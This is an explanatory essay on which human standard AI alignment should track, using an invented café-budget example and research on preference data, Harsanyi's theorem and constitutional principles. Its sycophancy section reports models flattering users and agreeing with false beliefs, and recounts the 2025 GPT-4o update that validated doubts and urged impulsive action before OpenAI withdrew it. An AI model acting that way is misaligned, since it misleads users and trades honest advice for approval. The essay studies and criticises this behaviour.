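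Some of the distance may be harmless. If GPT-4o had rated every paper 1 point higher than people would, the distance would be about the same, but the papers would stay in the same order. But the functions also seem to differ in shape. Better presentation raised people's overall ratings at a nearly constant rate. For GPT-4o, each further improvement in presentation added less than the one before when the other two scores were 2, and more than the one before when they were 3. Kitch and Shah treat this difference as tentative because GPT-4o used a narrow range of scores.

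The steadier of the two models, both from 2024, was also closer to people, so the study doesn't suggest that consistency makes a judge worse. But a developer who measured only noise would have ranked Llama 3.1 70B slightly above the human reviewers, even though its priorities put its ratings about 2.3 points away from theirs.

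## Why it is hard to say what a model should be consistent with

GPT-4o's distance from the human reviewers is an error only if the reviewers' priorities are the right standard. Every measure described so far rests on a similar assumption, because each compares a model with judgments that people happened to record. A model could match all of those judgments and still give advice that people later regret.

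Consider an invented case. A woman tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job and spend her savings on opening a café. She pastes in her budget and asks for a resignation letter. The budget leaves out the rent, and with rent included the café would lose money every month. The model could respond in several ways:

- Response A praises the plan and writes the letter.
- Response B points out the missing rent, then writes the letter.
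- Response C points out the missing rent and declines to write the letter until the budget works.

### The candidate standards

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between AI systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He then asks how people with different values could fairly choose principles for AI. The table applies the main candidates to the café.

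| What the model should match | Response it favours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses on the spot | A, if she wants encouragement | She doesn't know about the rent |
| What she would choose if informed | B, if she would still want to leave her job | Someone has to guess what she would choose |
| What is good for her | C, if losing her savings would do her lasting harm | Someone else has to decide what is good for her |
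| A written set of principles | B or C, depending on whether respect for her choice outweighs preventing harm | Principles conflict |
| What people would settle on through a fair procedure | Perhaps B, if they want both honest advice and control over their own lives | Different procedures can give different answers |

Her instruction, taken literally, favours A or B, since both supply the letter. Gabriel uses the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, to show why literal obedience is a poor goal. She presumably intends to keep her café open, so a model that served her intention would mention the rent. But people can also intend harm or base their intentions on mistakes.

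Revealed preferences, the ones people show through their behaviour, have practical advantages. Developers can observe behaviour, and a system that has learned from it can react without waiting for instructions. However, the same choice can have many motives. Someone may pick an answer because they want comfort, or because they haven't noticed what it leaves out. Gabriel adds that people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and that they adapt to bad circumstances. Someone who has only ever had careless medical advice may be satisfied with a careless answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that, for similar reasons, revealed preferences are not a sufficient standard.

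Informed preferences are what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Developers can approximate them by giving annotators better information, as the Skywork team did with search engines and guidelines. But Gabriel cites the philosopher David Hume's view that even a fully informed and logical person can want to harm herself or someone else.

A model could instead promote her well-being. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want, because most accept that health, security, relationships and autonomy are part of a good life. But C is better for her security and B for her autonomy. Something can also be in a person's interest without being right. If half the savings belong to her husband, who knows nothing about the plan, spending them could benefit her and still wrong him.

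Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning what an individual or a society believes the system morally ought to do. Values can combine several of the other standards. For example, a model could follow a person's wishes unless that would harm someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as the criteria that people use when making a choice and care about for their own sake, not merely as a means to something else. Under this definition, developers would ask the woman which response she likes and also what matters to her in deciding about the café.

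### The argument over preferences

There is a serious case for using preferences as the standard. The woman knows more than any annotator or company about how much she dislikes her job and how much risk she can bear. Any standard that overrides her preferences gives someone else power over her decision, and that person can also be wrong. She doesn't know about the rent, but that is a reason to tell her and then respect what she wants.

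There is also a mathematical argument, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose everyone ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the values a person gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose everyone also agrees on the probabilities, an AI system ranks prospects in the same way, and the system prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone else does. Then the value U that the system gives to an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the values that the n people give to it:

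U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights can differ between people but not between outcomes.

Other rules fail because they can overrule a preference that everyone shares. For example, two people might face a choice between a certain outcome that each values at 0.4 and a coin flip that gives one of them an outcome worth 1 and the other an outcome worth 0. Each expects 0.5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. A system that scores every outcome by how the worse-off person fares gives the certain outcome 0.4 and the coin flip 0, so it chooses the certain outcome. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because a person who didn't know whose life they would lead, and was neutral about risk, would treat every position as equally likely.

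*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumptions behind this argument. A person may be unable to rank security against freedom and yet not consider them equally good, in which case giving each option a single number can't represent her preferences. Her preferences may also change as she learns or takes up a new way of life, and a model that serves her current preferences may influence her later ones. Adding up values across people requires a common scale, which the theorem doesn't supply.

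Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preference datasets mostly don't contain the preferences that Harsanyi's theorem is about. An annotator who compares responses to the café question is judging which response is more helpful or less harmful, not deciding whether to open a café herself. They call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. The theorem most naturally applies to what people want for their own lives, so it gives no direct reason to add up annotators' verdicts about helpfulness.

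If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most might say yes. Adding up those answers measures users' enjoyment but leaves out the interests of the people who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that a fair rule might give the owners a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a particular form of discrimination, a majority vote will allow it, so developers might give more weight to the people it affects.

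They propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects her deeper values as well as her immediate request, and doesn't harm others. In the café case, these standards favour B, but the assistant might refuse to help her spend her husband's share in secret.

This proposal keeps preference data but uses it as evidence of what good assistance is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people readily trade one benefit against another. Both sides would therefore collect human judgments in practice, but they disagree when an informed person still wants something that the standard rules out. For example, the woman might see the corrected budget and still want the model to call it sound. Doing so would satisfy her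 preference but violate a standard of honesty.

### When people choose the worse response

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, often at the expense of the truth. If people reward it, training on their choices will favour sycophantic responses.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for such a reward in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. It described each pair of responses by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, so annotators didn't simply want flattery. But an annotator can recognise agreement at a glance, and has to check the budget to see that B is more accurate.

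*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a weaker and more mixed pattern in Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Its grading method accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the difference varied by dataset. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If the woman's budget had been correct, a response that praised it could have been more agreeable and more accurate.

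Training can amplify a small bias. Suppose 55% of people choose the flattering response when two responses are otherwise equal, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, the trained model is about 7.4 times as likely to write the flattering response as the other one.

Users may not notice sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Asking users whether a model is biased is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy. The same paper cites tests of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion,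 such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' approval helped a worse model reach the public. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

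The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. The company chose the favourable results over the testers' doubts and released the update.

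By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up ratings. The case is clearer evidence about evaluation than about training, because users' favourable reactions helped justify releasing a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

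OpenAI's planned remedies rely on different standards. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would still follow users' preferences, but the ones they have after living with the advice. The longer account also commits OpenAI to changes that let a written standard override what users choose. OpenAI will block a release over problems with honesty or personality even when users' ratings are good, and will test more carefully whether models follow its Model Spec, a written description of how they should behave that discourages sycophancy.

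### What even perfect comparisons can miss

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that an annotator's choices can be insufficient for training a good model even if she is fully informed and always recognises the more valuable of two responses.

One account treats a language model as a set of strategies, learned before preference training, and a rule for choosing a strategy for each prompt. Preference training changes only the rule. Possible prompts far outnumber strategies, and the model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

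The table applies their simplest example to business plans, with made-up values. The model can't tell in advance which of three plans is flawed, so it must use the same strategy for all three.

| Strategy | Sound plan | Another sound plan | Flawed plan | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Warn at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Check the figures first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

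Checking the figures is never the best response to a plan, because it takes longer than giving the right verdict at once. But checking has the highest total value across the three plans, because it is nearly as good as the best response each time. Pooled fitting still selects immediate encouragement, which wins the most comparisons. A majority vote across the plans would too, because encouragement beats checking on two of the three.

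A better algorithm couldn't solve this problem with the same data, because identical comparisons can come from cases where different strategies are best. If checking were worth only 0.1 on every plan, the annotator would rank the strategies in the same order each time, but checking would have the lowest total, 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues extend this to any model and any training method that uses only such comparisons. When prompts greatly outnumber strategies, there are always some values for which:

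distortion ≥ constant × √(number of strategies)

Distortion is again the factor by which the result falls short of the best achievable value. Quadrupling the number of strategies doubles this lower limit on worst-case distortion. In Gölz and colleagues' examples, distortion arose because people wanted different things, but here it can arise with a single annotator who never errs.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Noise could also help, because under the usual Bradley–Terry formula the rate of apparent mistakes reveals how far apart two values are. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real noise follows this formula. They also consider a formula in which the chance of choosing a response equals its value divided by the sum of both values. Under that formula, the lower limit grows in proportion to the number of strategies, which is even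 faster than without noise.

Their practical example is backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders its work while solving a problem. Backtracking can catch errors, but it is wasted effort when the first attempt was right. The researchers took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and generated two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were very short or the ones OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT.

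The test used a judge model, so it doesn't show what people would choose. Preferring the shorter of two correct answers is also reasonable. But training on those choices discourages backtracking on other questions, where it would have prevented a mistake. Developers could avoid this particular problem by showing annotators only the final answers.

A more general remedy is to have annotators declare a tie unless one response is much better. If they ignored differences of 0.2 or less in the business example, checking would win three comparisons and lose none, while immediate encouragement would win two and lose two. This works only when small differences don't matter. Zhao and colleagues think it is more promising to add a few numerical scores, or to have annotators flag especially bad responses. They cite a method that uses scores to keep distortion below a fixed limit. The number of scores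 it needs is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. But the scores would have to reflect the true values, and people's scores are often inconsistent.

### Whether written principles settle the question

Written principles can rule out response A even if everyone likes it. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model applies a list of principles to possible responses, which replaces human judgments about harmfulness. But someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. According to Anthropic, the model applies one randomly chosen principle at a time, so a conflict between honesty and respect for the woman's choice could be resolved one way in one comparison and the other way in the next.

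Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles leave a decision open. They compare annotators to judges. Both apply general rules to particular cases, but judges explain their decisions and other courts can review them. They used the test pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of human judgments about safety. Their 21 principles came from the starting list of Collective Constitutional AI, a project for developing principles with public input. For each pair and principle, they used GPT-4o to label which response followed the principle better, or that neither clearly did.

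The researchers then sorted the pairs into three classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of the pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Developers can't easily eliminate both conflict and indifference. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs undecided but would probably produce more conflicts, while narrower principles would conflict less but apply to fewer pairs.

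Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it contradicts a consensus. When principles conflicted, they measured how often an annotator sided with each one. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the results, with principles in place of responses, to give each principle a weight. Ranking the principles by weight shows which ones the annotator tends to favor. The table gives the share of arbitrary choices and the share of principle pairs that a model ranks in the opposite order from the human annotators. A random order would differ on about 50% of pairs.

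| Who chose | Arbitrary choices, HH-RLHF | Arbitrary choices, PKU | Principles in opposite order, HH-RLHF | Principles in opposite order, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B policy | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
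| Mistral 7B policy | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's low rate of arbitrary choices means little, because the same model had decided which response each principle favoured. The human rates are also weaker evidence of arbitrary judgment than the name suggests. A single principle can create a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response, and an annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. If the 63% agreement rate given earlier is right, HH-RLHF annotators disagree with one another about 37% of the time, which is more often than they contradicted the consensus, although pairs with a consensus may be easier to judge than average.

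When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, the annotators most often favored the ones against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave the lowest priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. These priorities fit a dataset about harmlessness, but the annotators didn't favor any principle in every conflict. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotators' general preferences ranked principles more like their helpfulness judgments did than like their safety judgments did.

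The reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the policies trained with them did not. Before this training, the Llama and Mistral models ordered 69.0% and 39.1% of the HH-RLHF principles differently from people. After it, the figures were 71.2% and 43.9%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested the policies by asking them to pick the better of two responses, so the results may not describe what the policies write. The Llama policy also went against the consensus more often than random choices would have, which suggests that it judged the responses badly.

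Buyl and colleagues recommend recording how annotators resolve conflicts between principles. In the café case, a developer would then have to state whether the model should choose B or C, and why. People who disagreed could at least see what the developer had decided.

### Who should decide

Someone also has to choose the principles and rank them. Gabriel argues that even a person who found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He considers three fairer approaches.

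One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the leading candidate, because many religious and philosophical traditions support them. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, forbid certain actions and give little guidance about others, such as whether a chatbot should write a resignation letter.

People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

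Another approach is to consider what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want to keep some control over it. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off people most. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for giving everyone equal weight. The results differ partly because even a fair procedure can depend on a disputed assumption, in this case about attitudes to risk. Harsanyi assumed that the person choosing is neutral about risk, but someone who fears ending up worst off has a reason to protect that position.

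People could also vote on individual responses or on general principles. Votes on responses face the problems described earlier, including inconsistent preferences and the limits of every voting rule. People would have fewer questions to settle if they publicly discussed and voted on principles, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can agree more easily on standards than on a common ranking of all outcomes. But Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that people would also have to decide which principles take priority in which situations.

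If people can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the ones those people would accept after a fair negotiation. This avoids the time and effort of an actual negotiation, but someone has to predict its outcome, and may predict that others would accept the standards she already favours.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that different people can use systems that follow different standards when a system has little effect on anyone but its user. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users and that it would let them choose among several personalities. The woman could then choose a blunt assistant or an encouraging one, but her choice wouldn't settle whether the assistant should help her spend her husband's savings, since he would bear part of the loss.
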